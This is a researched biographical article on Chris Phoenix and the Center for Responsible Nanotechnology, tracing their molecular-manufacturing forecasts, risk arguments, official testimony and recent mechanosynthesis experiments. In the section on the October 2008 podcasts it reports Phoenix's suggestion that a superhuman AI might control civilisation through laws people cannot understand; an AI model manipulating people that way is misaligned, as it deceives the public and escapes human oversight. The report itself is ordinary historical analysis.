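# Chris Phoenix's talks, interviews and conference appearances on nanotechnology risk

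## Chris Phoenix, molecular manufacturing and the interview of December 2001

Chris Phoenix is a software engineer who spent the 2000s warning officials, futurists and general readers about molecular manufacturing, a proposed way of building products by computer-controlled chemical reactions between individual molecules. In December 2002 he and Mike Treder, who had worked in business and communications, founded the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology (CRN), a volunteer organisation, and Phoenix became its Director of Research. Nobody has built a molecular manufacturing system. At the time, Phoenix expected the technology within years, but some prominent chemists thought it impossible.

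### Career and the founding of CRN

In 1988, at seventeen, Phoenix took a Stanford University class, "Nanotechnology and Exploratory Engineering", with Eric Drexler, the engineer who had introduced the word "nanotechnology" a few years before. According to the biography on his Nanotechnology Now author page, Phoenix took a master's degree in computer science at Stanford in 1991, wrote embedded software (the programs inside devices) for six years, and then changed careers to dyslexia correction. He pursued nanotechnology in his own time, going to conferences, helping to review a major book and a doctoral thesis, and co-moderating sci.nanotech, an internet discussion group. He was also a Senior Associate of the Foresight Institute, which Drexler and Christine Peterson had founded in 1986 to prepare society for nanotechnology.

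Phoenix's technical work also consisted of designs on paper for machines that no one could yet make, rather than laboratory chemistry. He and Robert Freitas, a designer of medical nanorobots, proposed a robotic system that would replace human blood. "Design of a Primitive Nanofactory", a peer-reviewed paper, is his best-known work, according to a speaker biography for the Future of Humanity Institute's *Global Catastrophic Risks Conference*.

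CRN grew out of an exchange of emails. Semiconductor Digest's *Voices from the grass roots call for responsible nano policy* (2003), a trade-press profile from May of that year, reports that Phoenix sent Treder his research on how rapidly the technology might develop, and Treder replied with the subject line "Holy hell!" At the time of the profile, Phoenix lived in Arizona and Treder in New York, and the two founders had never met. In its founding press release, the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology (2003) said it aimed for a world that uses nanotechnology widely for good purposes while "effective administration" limits the malicious ones. Phoenix described CRN's role in the same release as mainly educational. He was soon working on CRN full-time.

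### Molecular manufacturing and the nanofactory

The word "nanotechnology" caused CRN trouble from the start, because it had come to cover two almost unrelated things. In a March 2004 newsletter issue by Rawstern, Phoenix and Chin, Phoenix explained the problem with a riddle about a wristwatch, a rock and a soap bubble, which are all about two inches wide but have almost nothing else in common. A list of "things about two inches wide" would be pointless, and he argued that nanotechnology is the same kind of list, made up of things several nanometres (billionths of a metre) wide.

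Phoenix also described how the list came about. Drexler had coined the term "nanotechnology" for machines that would build things by positioning molecules. The officials who ran the US government's National Nanotechnology Initiative wanted to fund work with nearer results, so they widened the definition to include anything smaller than 100 nanometres with new and interesting properties. Most of what is now called nanotechnology falls under this wider definition, including mineral particles in sunscreen, stain-resistant cloth treatments and the finest features of computer chips. The risks of these existing nanoscale technologies are mostly those of new chemicals, such as whether a particle damages cells or persists in the environment. The risks of molecular manufacturing, which does not exist, would come from what people chose to make with it.

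In molecular manufacturing, a mechanical device would hold a reactive molecule, carry it to a chosen spot on the workpiece and press it there until a bond formed. Drexler calls this mechanosynthesis. In ordinary chemistry, by contrast, molecules drift about in a liquid or gas and collide at random, and the chemist chooses conditions under which the collisions tend to give the wanted product. A nanofactory would be a desktop machine containing vast numbers of these mechanical devices. In Drexler's description in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003), conveyors carry the parts, the smallest devices join molecules into small components, and larger devices join those into bigger ones, up to a product that a person can hold. Computers direct every step, and no part of the machine is alive or moves about freely.

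Molecular manufacturing would be more than a better workshop because of its speed and its ability to copy itself. Parts a million times smaller can repeat their motions a million times as often, so Drexler expected output per kilogram of machinery to rise by the same factor. A nanofactory could also make a second nanofactory, and both could then make more, so capacity would keep doubling for as long as raw material lasted. This is called exponential manufacturing. *A conversation with Chris Phoenix on August 20, 2014* (2014), a set of notes by the charity evaluator GiveWell, records his example of a factory that copies itself in a day and could become a billion factories in a month. Thirty daily doublings would produce about 1.07 billion. The same growth would be possible whether the factories made water filters or weapons.

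Drexler and the Nobel-winning chemist Richard Smalley disagreed about whether any of it could work. Three months before Phoenix's interview, Smalley wrote in the Scientific American article *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots* that Drexler's nanometre-scale robots would "never" arrive. In the later exchange that Baum introduced, Drexler argued that mechanical positioning prevents most unwanted reactions, because molecules that never meet cannot react. Smalley replied in the closing letter that pushing two molecules together mostly produces the wrong reaction, and that reliable control needs something like an enzyme working in a liquid.

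### The interview of December 2001

Nanotechnology Now (2001) put nine questions to Phoenix in December 2001, a year before CRN existed. He spoke only for himself, and to a friendly audience. The questions assumed that molecular manufacturing would arrive. The last was whether he was ready to become "Transhuman", which means using technology to go beyond ordinary human limits. He said he was, and that he looked forward to improving himself radically, with some caution but no particular limit.

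A year earlier, Phoenix had expected molecular manufacturing in 2010, but he now thought 2008 more likely. In six to ten years he expected the first assembler able to copy itself, meaning a device of diamond-like material, with every atom in its designed place, that could build a duplicate. He thought a tabletop factory would follow within months if the software was ready. His dates do not quite agree. Asked about the world twenty-five years ahead, he declined to predict it because that would be fifteen years after the technology arrived, which puts its arrival at about 2011 rather than 2008.

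The evidence he offered was thin. He mentioned a new rigid way to link silicon-oxygen crystals one nanometre across, and a sensing technology that he felt he "probably shouldn't talk about yet". He also expected drugs based on buckyballs (hollow cages of carbon atoms) and molecular circuits to reach the market soon and keep industry interested. None of these amounts to a machine placing a molecule where a designer wants it and making it stick. He singled out only one obstacle, software. He thought nobody was writing programs to design and run products with 10^20 moving parts, and that without them the biggest limit on the technology would be that people did not know how to use it.

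That is a programmer's worry, and it seems to have been the wrong one. Phoenix had named Zyvex, a small Texas company, as the firm to watch because it was trying to build an assembler and would use every breakthrough available. About seventeen months later its founder, James Von Ehr, told Semiconductor Digest that major technical hurdles remained and that the goal looked "a decade or more away". The National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), a chapter in a committee's review of the federal nanotechnology programme, concluded that no one could yet reliably predict the attainable speeds, error rates and efficiencies of such systems, partly because experimenters had not demonstrated many of the key underlying concepts.

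Researchers have now carried out some of those demonstrations. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, report using mechanical motion to move pairs of carbon atoms from a carrier molecule to chosen sites on a silicon surface. The basic step succeeded in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93%. The team placed eighteen carbon atoms in the shape of an X and extended a two-carbon unit into a four-carbon chain by adding a second pair. Freitas, Phoenix's former co-author, is one of the contributors. At least for this reaction, which needed no enzyme or water, the result counts against Smalley's claim that pushing molecules together usually gives the wrong reaction. Smalley had also said that very few reactions would work reliably, and one family of carbon transfers does not settle whether he was right.

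It is also far from what Phoenix forecast for 2008. The researchers worked at four degrees above absolute zero, bringing the two surfaces 50 trillionths of a metre closer on each try and taking an image after each step to see whether the carbon had moved. The twenty-five-year period that Phoenix declined to make predictions about ended in December 2026. That month, *Engines of Creation at 40* (Ventura, 2026), a sympathetic survey of Drexler's ideas, still described the nanofactory as a long-term goal.

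### Underuse as the greatest danger

Phoenix thought the technology was about seven years off, but the interview is not alarmist. The interviewer asked what the public could do to avoid dangerous outcomes such as grey goo, a scenario in which free-roaming self-copying machines consume the living world. Phoenix advised readers not to focus on it. He said it sounded scary but was quite unlikely (he set out the reasons elsewhere), and that the people at Foresight already knew about it and were writing safety guidelines.

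Phoenix thought the most dangerous possibility was that people would make too little use of molecular manufacturing, because this was more likely than the frightening scenarios and the loss would be enormous. He said that fifty million people die each year and that the technology could save most of them. That figure includes deaths among the old, so his claim goes well beyond clean water and cheap medicine for the poor. It requires machines that could hold off ageing, or at least most of what kills old people. Phoenix plainly meant this, since he told readers that without the technology "you and everyone you know will be dead in a few decades".

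If a working nanofactory would prevent tens of millions of deaths a year, it is hard to avoid the conclusion that each year of delay or restriction would lead to more deaths than almost any accident. But this assumes that a nanofactory could be built soon and that medicine would know what to build with it. A nanofactory would make whatever design its owner gave it, but somebody would still have to find out which device stops a cancer. Phoenix's remark about missing software points to the same gap, though he did not connect the two.

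He recognized that saving these lives would take more than invention. Getting the technology to disadvantaged people had to be balanced against the profits that would pay for research and the regulation needed to keep it from terrorists. He therefore advised the public to learn how political and economic systems work and then press those systems to use the new abilities well, because people who do not know of a benefit will not ask for it. Readers who still worried about grey goo, he said, could lobby their politicians to adopt the guidelines and promote research "in the free world".

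The extreme case of underuse is relinquishment, which means giving up a technology altogether because of its dangers. Phoenix thought that trying to relinquish molecular manufacturing would be "extremely bad". When the interviewer asked which event had concerned him most, he chose the public reaction to human cloning, although cloning had little to do with nanotechnology. The reaction troubled him because he judged it irrational and far out of proportion to cloning's actual effects, and it was working anyway. He thought it might even produce global legal structures for suppressing an unpopular technology, and that opponents of technology in general were getting "a lot of practice". He feared that once governments had the legal means to ban one line of research worldwide, they could use them against another.

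Phoenix drew some hope from the aftermath of the September 11, 2001 attacks. The attackers had used low-tech means, which made technology look more like a solution than a problem. There had also been no significant follow-up. Although only three months had passed, he took this as a sign that people could control the downsides of powerful technologies if they put in enough effort.

### Human-level AI, and what the interview leaves out

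Asked where mature molecular manufacturing would bring the most drastic changes, Phoenix began with human-level AI, which he expected the technology to enable and which would "probably have the biggest effect". He gave this prediction a single line, with no argument and no explanation of how the technology would enable AI. The most likely link is cheap computing power, since CRN's founding release, a year later, described a supercomputer smaller than a grain of sand. Phoenix listed AI as a change, not as a danger, and then moved on to distribution, intellectual property, scarcity and lifespan. In 2026, Ventura describes the reverse dependence, with researchers using AI to design proteins and plan materials experiments, which are among the foundations on which a nanofactory might one day be built.

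Phoenix also had a theory that people ignore any technology they are not ready to use, so individuals "don't necessarily need to prepare for nanotech at all". In January 2003, he said in the founding release of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology that "we must not be caught unprepared".

The interview's largest omission is war between states. Phoenix did not mention an arms race, a first strike or a government misusing the technology. The interviewer never asked about war, but Phoenix could have raised it when asked about dangers and about his greatest concern. He brought up a Manhattan Project as something that might usefully speed up development. Regulation comes up mainly as a guard against terrorists, and otherwise as one more thing industry would have to adjust to.

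Some of this changed well before the interviews from 2005 on. In *Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology*, Phoenix and Treder (2003) proposed building the whole manufacturing system around a centrally controlled nanofactory. In February 2003 the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology (CRN) rejected relinquishment, as Phoenix had in 2001, but now called unfettered development just as irresponsible. In the same release, *Patchwork regulation of nanotech could be grave danger, warns CRN* (2003), Treder named governments among the possible abusers. By May, CRN's published list of dangers included unstable arms races alongside economic disruption, terrorism and black markets. Phoenix had given a partial explanation in CRN's founding release: "The more we investigate, however, the more urgency we see."

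## What Phoenix and CRN told interviewers from 2005 onwards

In February 2005 Rocky Rawstern, the editor of Nanotechnology Now, interviewed Phoenix and Treder for the site's newsletter, NanoNews-Now. A year later the futurist Jamais Cascio interviewed the two founders at greater length for WorldChanging, a website on technology and sustainability. They answered jointly both times, so a reader cannot tell who wrote which answer. Phoenix spoke for himself again in two podcast episodes in 2008 and in a conversation with GiveWell in 2014.

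Both interviewers were close to CRN. Nanotechnology Now had published Phoenix's articles and, according to the Foresight Institute's *Best of 2003 awards from Nanotechnology Now*, had named CRN "Best of the Best" and "Best Advocate" for that year. Cascio disclosed in the interview that he sat on CRN's task force of more than sixty experts. Both interviewers are also listed as contributors to CRN's *Nanotechnology Tomorrows*, a later set of fictional scenarios. Cascio still asked harder questions than Rawstern, but neither asked CRN to defend the claim that a nanofactory could work.

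### The 2005 interview

CRN told Rawstern that ordinary nanotechnology uses equipment that can pass very little information down to the molecular scale, so its products are small, simple or both. Molecular manufacturing would connect computers directly to the chemical reactions. The precision of chemical bonds would make it easier to build good tools, and eventually the system could build its own construction equipment, which CRN called "nano building nano". CRN said that even a primitive version would be useful, but only exponential manufacturing would be revolutionary.

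CRN expected this in ten to fifteen years, or conceivably in less than ten with enough effort. It thought an engineering project on the scale of the Manhattan Project could already develop the technology, or would soon be able to. In its view, the main breakthrough still needed was "not in science, but in scientists", who had to recognise how powerful the approach was. In *Molecular Manufacturing*, a press release from the next month, Treder (2005) quoted Phoenix as saying that the goal seemed less intimidating once it was broken into stages.

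CRN stressed to Rawstern the danger that new and powerful products might appear "too quickly for sensible policymaking", and that without preparation the economic and geopolitical effects could be severe. It asked for research into the likely effects on society's institutions, because nobody had yet studied those effects adequately, but did not propose a policy in this interview. CRN had drawn up a list of research topics and set up a website where researchers could compare results.

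Rawstern asked Douglas Parr, the chief scientist of Greenpeace UK, similar questions for the same issue. Parr said that a technology's effects are not fixed in advance, because the choices of funders, companies and governments shape them. CRN spoke of molecular manufacturing more as something that would arrive and that society had to prepare for. Parr's point also applies to CRN's forecast, which depended on somebody choosing to pay for a very large project.

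### What CRN meant by "responsible"

Cascio (2006), in *Revolution in a Box*, put the interview together from several months of emails. He asked what responsible nanotechnology would look like, and CRN gave a definition in five parts:

- effective precautions against a new arms race;
- no monopoly by one nation, one bloc or one multinational corporation;
- wide sharing of the benefits, so that no "nano-divide" opens up;
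- sensible global regulation that takes account of both good and bad effects on the environment;
- precautions against severe economic disruption and the social chaos and suffering it could bring.

Some of these goals conflict. A single power could prevent an arms race by getting so far ahead that nobody else tries to compete, but that would create the monopoly CRN also wanted to prevent.

CRN placed itself between relinquishment and what it called resignation, meaning giving up on managing the technology. It wanted development to go as fast as safety allowed, arguing that the technology was risky and that "the only realistic alternative to responsible development is irresponsible development". This follows only if somebody is going to build nanofactories soon whatever CRN advises, but it was also possible that hardly anyone would try. In 2014 Phoenix himself told GiveWell that spending on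 the technology was around $1 million a year, unless a secret project existed.

Cascio also asked about the precautionary principle, the idea that uncertainty about a danger is a reason for caution. CRN distinguished two forms. The strict form forbids any action that might pose a risk, and CRN rejected it because it ignores the risks of doing nothing. Under the active form, people choose less risky alternatives where they exist and take responsibility for the risks that remain. CRN accepted this form and concluded that the world should find the least risky feasible plan. But choosing that plan requires comparing plans, and CRN had told Rawstern that the necessary studies did not exist. The active form therefore supported CRN's call for research better than its call for rapid development.

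### The risks in CRN's order

CRN's biggest concern was military power. A medium-sized or larger nation that alone possessed the technology would be a superpower, and probably the only one if it was ruthless enough. Other nations would see this coming, so CRN expected arms races and pre-emptive strikes. It said such a race looked less stable than the nuclear arms race "for several reasons", which it did not give. Phoenix gave some in 2014, when he told GiveWell that attacks and defences would be so varied and change so fast that states might be unable to rely on mutual destruction to prevent war. A state might then devastate a rival's technological base, or force intrusive surveillance on it, before the rival could build nanofactories.

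CRN next raised several related security problems. If nanofactories spread, many people could build automated weapons, and it might become harder to hold anyone accountable for using them. CRN thought the police could struggle to control such a society without substantially weakening civil rights and even human rights. It cited internet viruses, spyware and phishing as a partial preview.

CRN then said that cheap, high-performance products would bring abundance but disrupt the economy, threatening jobs in manufacturing, transport and mining. It also raised environmental damage, mainly because people might use cheap products so much more. Supersonic and ballistic transport, for example, could use far more energy than present travel. Cascio also worried about rubbish. CRN replied that products made mostly of carbon would burn easily, and that a closed system could sort the gases and reuse the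 atoms.

The last risk was failure to use the technology for good. CRN feared that military secrecy, needless safety rules or intellectual property law could let millions of people die unnecessarily. Phoenix had put this danger first in 2001. CRN may not have thought it the least important, even though it came last here, because elsewhere in the interview CRN called the benefits lost to excessive regulation one of its primary concerns. But CRN also said that medicines would not be among the early products, since making them would require too many different reactions. It expected tiny robots and sensors to speed up medical research, which would save lives more slowly than manufacturing drugs directly.

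### Thousands of nanofactories in a day

When Cascio asked what made nanofactories so different from other means of production, CRN said that a person with one could build "thousands of additional nanofactories in a day or less". If every factory copies itself once per round, the total doubles each time, so one factory becomes 1,024 after ten rounds, 2,048 after eleven and 4,096 after twelve. Completing ten to twelve rounds in 24 hours would leave between 2 hours and 2 hours 24 minutes for each.

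That is slightly faster than the limit Drexler had set. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* lists capabilities from his book *Nanosystems*, including a production system that doubles itself in less than 10,000 seconds, or about 2 hours 47 minutes. At exactly that rate, one factory would become 256 after eight doublings in a day. If each factory made one copy a day, as in Phoenix's 2014 example, reaching 4,096 would take twelve days.

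The claim also assumes that the inputs can be supplied fast enough. CRN gave no weight for a nanofactory here, but if one weighed ten kilograms and consisted mostly of diamond, twelve doublings would use about 41 tonnes of purified raw material, half of it in the last two hours.

Energy is a bigger difficulty. CRN said that building a product might take several times the energy in its chemical bonds, and diamond's bond energy is about 59 megajoules per kilogram. At three times that figure, each factory would draw roughly 250 kilowatts for two hours while making its copy, and would have to release much of that energy as heat. In the last round, 2,048 factories would draw about 500 megawatts, the output of a fair-sized power station.

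Cascio raised the problem of power, and CRN answered that nanofactories could build a huge solar array, which would generate the energy used to build it in a few days. But at that rate the array could double only every few days, and once the factories had used up the existing energy supply, they would have to slow down to the same pace.

A few faulty copies would not matter much. If one copy in ten failed, twelve rounds of copying would still leave about 2,200 working factories. Errors inside each factory are more serious. Ten kilograms of carbon contain about 5 × 10^26 atoms, so one mistake per billion atoms would leave 5 × 10^17 atoms out of place, and the machine would still have to work as fast as its parent.

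Cascio objected that large projects also take time to design. CRN replied that engineers spend much of hardware development coping with slow and expensive prototypes, and that if they could build a new one in a few hours, they could skip a lot of this work, though less of it for safety-critical systems. This is a reasonable answer for products that engineers can safely test by breaking them, but it applies less well to planetary-scale construction, another of CRN's examples.

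### Would an open approach add much danger?

Cascio favoured openness as a defence against dangerous technology. His examples were open-source software, which most experts considered more secure than closed code, and the response to SARS, which drew on open access to the virus genome. He asked CRN whether an open approach to nanotechnology might also prevent disasters.

CRN thought that a totally closed system could in principle stop hobbyists from building dangerous self-copying machines. It would fail if the people in charge were "insanely stupid", and one of the founders, writing in the first person, did not think anyone could rule that out. In a partly closed system, governments would ban open-source designs but bootleg nanofactories would be available, so criminals and rebellious hobbyists would remain a danger. CRN judged that a fully open approach "probably would not increase the danger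 much" compared with a partly closed one, and would certainly improve people's ability to respond. It said that even a thousand people or groups with access could cause disaster, and that a million or a billion might not be much worse.

This last step is doubtful. Suppose each group has the same chance *p* of causing a catastrophe in a given year, independently of the others. With *N* groups, the chance of at least one catastrophe that year is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. If *p* is one in a hundred, a thousand groups make catastrophe almost certain, and adding more changes little. If *p* is one in a million, the chance is 0.1% with a thousand groups and 63% with a million. CRN's claim therefore holds only if limited access would already be ruinous. The calculation leaves out one of CRN's worries, that a thousand owners would have everyone else at their mercy, which wider access would help with.

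The argument also holds that openness produces better defences. Phoenix later undercut this claim when he told GiveWell that attacking with nanofactories would be much easier than defending against the weapons they built. If so, publishing a design would help attackers more than defenders, unless defenders had some other large advantage. CRN conceded to Cascio that the danger from criminals and hobbyists needed a lot more research.

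CRN's comparison also left out the option it had been promoting, which *CRN at Five Years Old* (Treder, 2008) described as wide distribution of personal nanofactories with built-in technical restrictions. If the restrictions held, people would get the benefits without everyone having the means to make weapons. The interview would have been a good place to ask how long the restrictions would hold against determined hobbyists.

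### The podcasts of October 2008

CRN told Cascio that it was too early to dismiss all top-down regulation, and that the world would need a mixture of central and "emergent" approaches. In February 2008 Treder still thought some worldwide restrictions would probably be necessary, though he acknowledged that CRN might be wrong to doubt a more hands-off approach. By October Phoenix was explaining why molecular manufacturing might be impossible to regulate.

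Phoenix appeared on a podcast hosted by Stephen Euin Cobb, in two episodes of a little under an hour each. The only written record is the show notes, which list his topics but not his reasoning. For the first episode, The Future And You (2008) lists the state of nanotechnology, the work of Zyvex and several questions about life extension, including how soon he expected human lifespans to become indefinite. The notes do not include the date he predicted.

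The second episode was more about control. According to The Future And You, Phoenix suggested that a superhuman AI might manipulate civilisation through an "increasingly Byzantine system of laws" that it would understand and people would not. He had not treated AI as a danger in 2001. In the episode, he also suggested that the big changes of the coming decades might arrive as many small ones and go unnoticed by most people. This is quite different from the sudden upheaval in the interviews with Rawstern and Cascio, although gradual change could also leave lawmakers behind.

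### The GiveWell conversation of 2014

By June 2012, The Future And You (2012) was listing CRN among Phoenix's "previous careers", and he was working on a small satellite and other electronics. He was still willing to discuss the risks in August 2014, when he spoke with Nick Beckstead of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for an investigation into whether molecular manufacturing could cause a global catastrophe.

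Phoenix again worried most about new weapons that factories could produce at an exponential rate. His examples included mosquito-like machines that deliver a deadly substance, and objects that alter a local climate by concentrating sunlight. He hoped these threats might never appear, since people had not pursued many dangerous uses of biotechnology and gasoline had not become a major threat as an incendiary.

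He described two ways the technology might develop. A government could develop it in a secret project like the Manhattan Project, perhaps in as few as ten years. There might be no warning, because the project could hire competent scientists too little known for anyone to notice that they had stopped publishing. Alternatively, a public community of hobbyists and academics, the "makers", could develop it piece by piece, probably starting with DNA that folds itself into useful shapes.

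GiveWell records that Phoenix had reversed his earlier position and now considered the maker path safer, because it would have no military component, would give society time to adjust, and would make a decisive national lead less likely. He thought that, with a well-planned start, makers had a reasonable chance of building cubic-micron objects within five years, but that they would not soon have a nanofactory. Early devices might place billions of molecules a second, but at a billion carbon atoms a second, building one gram would take about 1.6 million years.

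The maker path would also give the technology to the people CRN had worried about in 2006. Phoenix seems to have recognised this. He proposed that a funder bring experts together to check his analysis and decide whether the technology was too dangerous for makers to pursue. CRN had told Rawstern nine years earlier that serious research was the most important need, and Phoenix was still asking for somebody to do it.

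### The forecasts and the state of the technology in 2026

The table compares forecasts by Phoenix and CRN. Its August 2003 entry comes from *Molecular Manufacturing* (2003), The Kurzweil Library's summary of an article by Phoenix.

| Date of forecast | Made by | Expected arrival | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2001 | Phoenix | About 2008 | Nanotechnology Now |
| Early 2003 | CRN | Possibly by 2010, likely by 2015, almost certainly by 2020 | Treder |
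| August 2003 | Phoenix | Perhaps 2013, with very little doubt by 2033 | The Kurzweil Library |
| February 2005 | CRN | 2015 to 2020, conceivably earlier | Rawstern |
| February 2008 | CRN | Possibly by 2010–2015, more plausibly by 2015–2020, almost certainly by 2020–2025 | Treder |
| August 2014 | Phoenix | As few as ten years after a secret government project began | GiveWell |

In February 2008 Treder acknowledged that CRN's dates had slipped by about five years. He was not discouraged, because he thought mainstream scientists had moved their estimates from "never" to around 2030 and that CRN had apparently won the argument over feasibility. That was premature, since GiveWell found in June 2015 that there was no scientific consensus on whether the technology was possible even in principle. Of the five people GiveWell had interviewed, Phoenix and Drexler expected it soonest.

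Even the dates that CRN called almost certain have now passed without a nanofactory. Phoenix's outer limit of 2033 has not yet passed. His forecast of 2014 was conditional on a government starting a project, so the passing of that year does not by itself prove it wrong.

The closest laboratory work comes from CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company with funding from the Canadian government and the Canadian Bank Note Company. It is a commercial venture that publishes its results, so it fits neither of the paths Phoenix described. Its researchers include Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, both of whom Phoenix had recommended to GiveWell.

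The company's method inverts the usual scanning microscope, in which a sharp tip moves over a flat sample. In *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025) used molecules standing on the sample as the tips and the flat end of a silicon probe as the building site. Each molecule can carry out a reaction, and the probe then moves to a fresh one. They listed challenges including making clean probes, checking the results, and bringing several molecules to the same spot in turn.

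Within months the group had done the last of these. Cowie and colleagues built a pattern of eight carbon atoms in four transfers, with success rates of 93%, 97%, 92% and 84%. Together these give about a 70% chance of completing all four without a mistake. This is impressive chemistry, but a nanofactory would need vastly longer sequences.

The results were less predictable on bare silicon. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) transferred carbon in only 107 of 197 attempts, and they could rarely aim for a particular structure that needed more than about five operations. They then replaced one germanium atom in the tool with carbon. The new tool removed silicon in all 63 attempts at 4 kelvin and all 100 at 77 kelvin. The team used it to remove about ten atoms in sequence, and also removed a stray atom to correct an error. This suggests that better tools can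 eliminate some of the errors, though it doesn't show that atoms can be added reliably.

CRN had told Cascio that hobbyists probably could not do this work if it needed a vacuum microscope cooled by liquid helium, but that a very competent hobbyist might manage with liquid nitrogen and an inert gas. Liquid nitrogen boils at 77 kelvin, so the removal of silicon meets the temperature condition, but the method still needs an ultra-high vacuum.

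Other groups are automating the labour. *Automated Construction of Artificial Lattice Structures with Designer Electronic States* (2025) describes a system that learned by trial and error to move carbon monoxide molecules across copper, then arranged them in a large lattice with much less human help. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reports an AI system at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that also manipulates individual molecules. This automation saves the operator time, but sliding molecules over a metal surface does not bond them into a solid product.

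Output remains the largest gap. In 2006 CRN told Cascio that Japanese experiments in moving silicon atoms were not a large-scale manufacturing technique, because the microscope they relied on was so much larger than the atoms. The Ottawa experiments have the same limitation. In *Roadmap on Atomic-scale Semiconductor Devices*, Schofield, Fisher and colleagues (2025) also identify throughput as the argument against atomic-scale manufacturing. They hope to overcome it by running large numbers of microscopic machines in parallel, which would eventually make parts for bigger products. None of these groups reports a molecular tool that has built another, as exponential manufacturing would require.

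## Phoenix before official panels and at conferences, 2003 to 2008

In these years Phoenix spoke to two official bodies in Washington, a group that advised an environmental regulator and a committee conducting a study Congress had ordered. In 2007 and 2008 he also took part in conferences whose audiences were already interested in far-off technologies.

### The Environmental Protection Agency panel

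Phoenix appeared on a panel on 11 December before the Science Advisory Board, a group of outside experts that advises the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Treder reported this the next day in *CRN Makes Presentation to EPA*. The notice gives no year, but the Foresight Institute ran it among its news from December 2003. The previous month, the EPA's *Science Advisory Board Staff Office; Notification of a Workshop on Environmental Protection* (2003) had announced a one-day workshop in Washington to introduce the board to emerging topics. This may have been the meeting where Phoenix appeared.

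The agency was assessing how nanotechnology might affect the environment. CRN posted a web page outlining what Phoenix presented, but Treder's notice gives only the general subject, not how Phoenix divided his time between existing nanoscale technologies, which the agency might soon have to regulate, and nanofactories.

Most of the dangers Phoenix was writing about at the time were outside the agency's work. In an article for the Federation of American Scientists that August, he had listed an unstable arms race, crime and terrorism, spying with microscopic devices, grey goo, economic disruption and a black market in nanofactories, according to The Kurzweil Library. Only grey goo is clearly an environmental problem, and he had called it quite unlikely in 2001. He also thought controlling the technology would probably require some form of international administration, which no national regulator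 could provide.

The board returned to nanotechnology at a larger workshop in December 2004, but Phoenix was not an invited speaker. Roland Clift of the University of Surrey gave the talk on nanotechnology. According to the EPA's *Nanotechnology, Biotechnology, and Information Technology* (2005), Clift listed "self-replicating robots and assemblers" among possible applications, along with batteries, paints and smart packaging. He was mostly concerned about particles, including whether standard toxicity tests would work on them and how people would be exposed. The group that discussed his talk asked for testing protocols, more public discussion and studies of products from manufacture to disposal, which are sensible measures for products such as sunscreen and fuel additives but would not help much with an arms race.

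### The change of wording in the 2003 act

The 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act became law on 3 December 2003. Foresight had expected it to require a study of molecular manufacturing, but the wording changed at the last minute. The final text, reprinted in the National Academy of Sciences' *A Matter of Size* (2006), requires a one-time study of the feasibility of "molecular self-assembly" for making materials and devices.

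In self-assembly, molecules drift in a liquid until they meet and stick to others with matching shapes and electrical charges. Living cells depend on it, and chemists use it routinely. Christine Peterson of Foresight therefore thought the new study was pointless, as she explained in an interview in *Self-Assembly*, the December 2004 issue of Rawstern's newsletter. Paul Holister, a nanotechnology newsletter editor quoted in the same issue, compared the study to one of whether a sharp knife can sharpen a stick.

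Phoenix, also interviewed for the issue, blamed the change on the NanoBusiness Alliance, a trade group. Citing the journalist Howard Lovy, he said the group had lobbied the committee that settled the bill's final text. The same negotiations had cut several other technical studies entirely. He said the purpose was "apparently" to turn attention away from molecular manufacturing. Mark Modzelewski, a spokesman for the Alliance, had given a different reason a year earlier. He told US News, in remarks the Foresight Institute reprinted, that neither legitimate scientists nor Congress had any interest in "playing with Drexler's futuristic sci-fi notions".

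Phoenix's technical objection was that self-assembly cannot make anything more complex than its ingredients and the process of mixing them. A self-assembling jigsaw puzzle could only make the picture already cut into its pieces. Molecular manufacturing would work more like a printer, since a fairly simple machine could make a more complicated product if given longer instructions. He added that self-assembly needs a solvent, which slows moving parts, whereas molecular manufacturing could do at least some of its work in gas or a vacuum.

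His political objection was that if the government ignored molecular manufacturing, nobody would study the policy problems until the technology existed, when it might be too late. He told Rawstern that the government was not looking and, worse, was "telling everyone else not to look". This was an overstatement, since within two months a committee of the National Academies, which had to carry out the study, heard a presentation it had requested from CRN. Peterson read the situation better. She understood that the committee was puzzled by the new wording and was going through the legislative history to find out what Congress had meant, and she had some hope that the original study would go ahead.

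The act also ordered a second study, on the responsible development of nanotechnology, which was much closer to CRN's interests. Congress asked whether the country needed standards or strategies for self-replicating nanoscale machines, their release into nature, defensive technologies, encryption, the enhancement of human intelligence and the development of artificial intelligence. The committee held a workshop on these matters in March 2005. Peterson attended, but the published lists of speakers and participants do not include Phoenix.

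One session did cover defensive technologies, human enhancement and ethics. But in the resulting chapter, the National Academies' *Responsible Development of Nanotechnology*, the committee explained that it had focused on current research into environmental, health and safety effects. For example, it reviewed experiments in which researchers put carbon nanotubes into the lungs of mice and rats, and found that far too little was known. The lobbying Phoenix complained about had not affected this second study, yet here too the committee gave most of its attention to existing materials.

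### The engineering case for the National Academies

The workshop on self-assembly took place in Washington on 9–11 February 2005. Phoenix spoke in a session called "Establishing a Common Language", alongside John Randall of Zyvex, the roboticist Ari Requicha and Ned Seeman, who builds structures and machines out of DNA. Other people spoke in the session on impacts and implications. Sean Murdock of the NanoBusiness Alliance was also on the programme. The audience included staff from the Department of Homeland Security, the State Department, the Office of Naval Research and the EPA.

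CRN presented an early version of a paper that Phoenix published as *Developing Molecular Manufacturing* (2005) the following month. He divided the development of the technology into three milestones:

- basic molecular manufacturing, in which a computer controls the precise assembly of molecules;
- exponential molecular manufacturing, in which such systems can build more usable systems;
- integrated molecular manufacturing, in which the system combines its tiny outputs into large products.

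He considered the first milestone almost achieved. Seeman and a colleague had built a DNA machine that joined short DNA strands in an order set by other strands. Noriaki Oyabu and colleagues in Japan had removed single silicon atoms from a surface and put them back by mechanical force alone, though they had not reported building a pattern. Neither was a general tool, because the DNA machine could not choose where to put the pieces, and Oyabu's microscope, which could, handled only one kind of atom.

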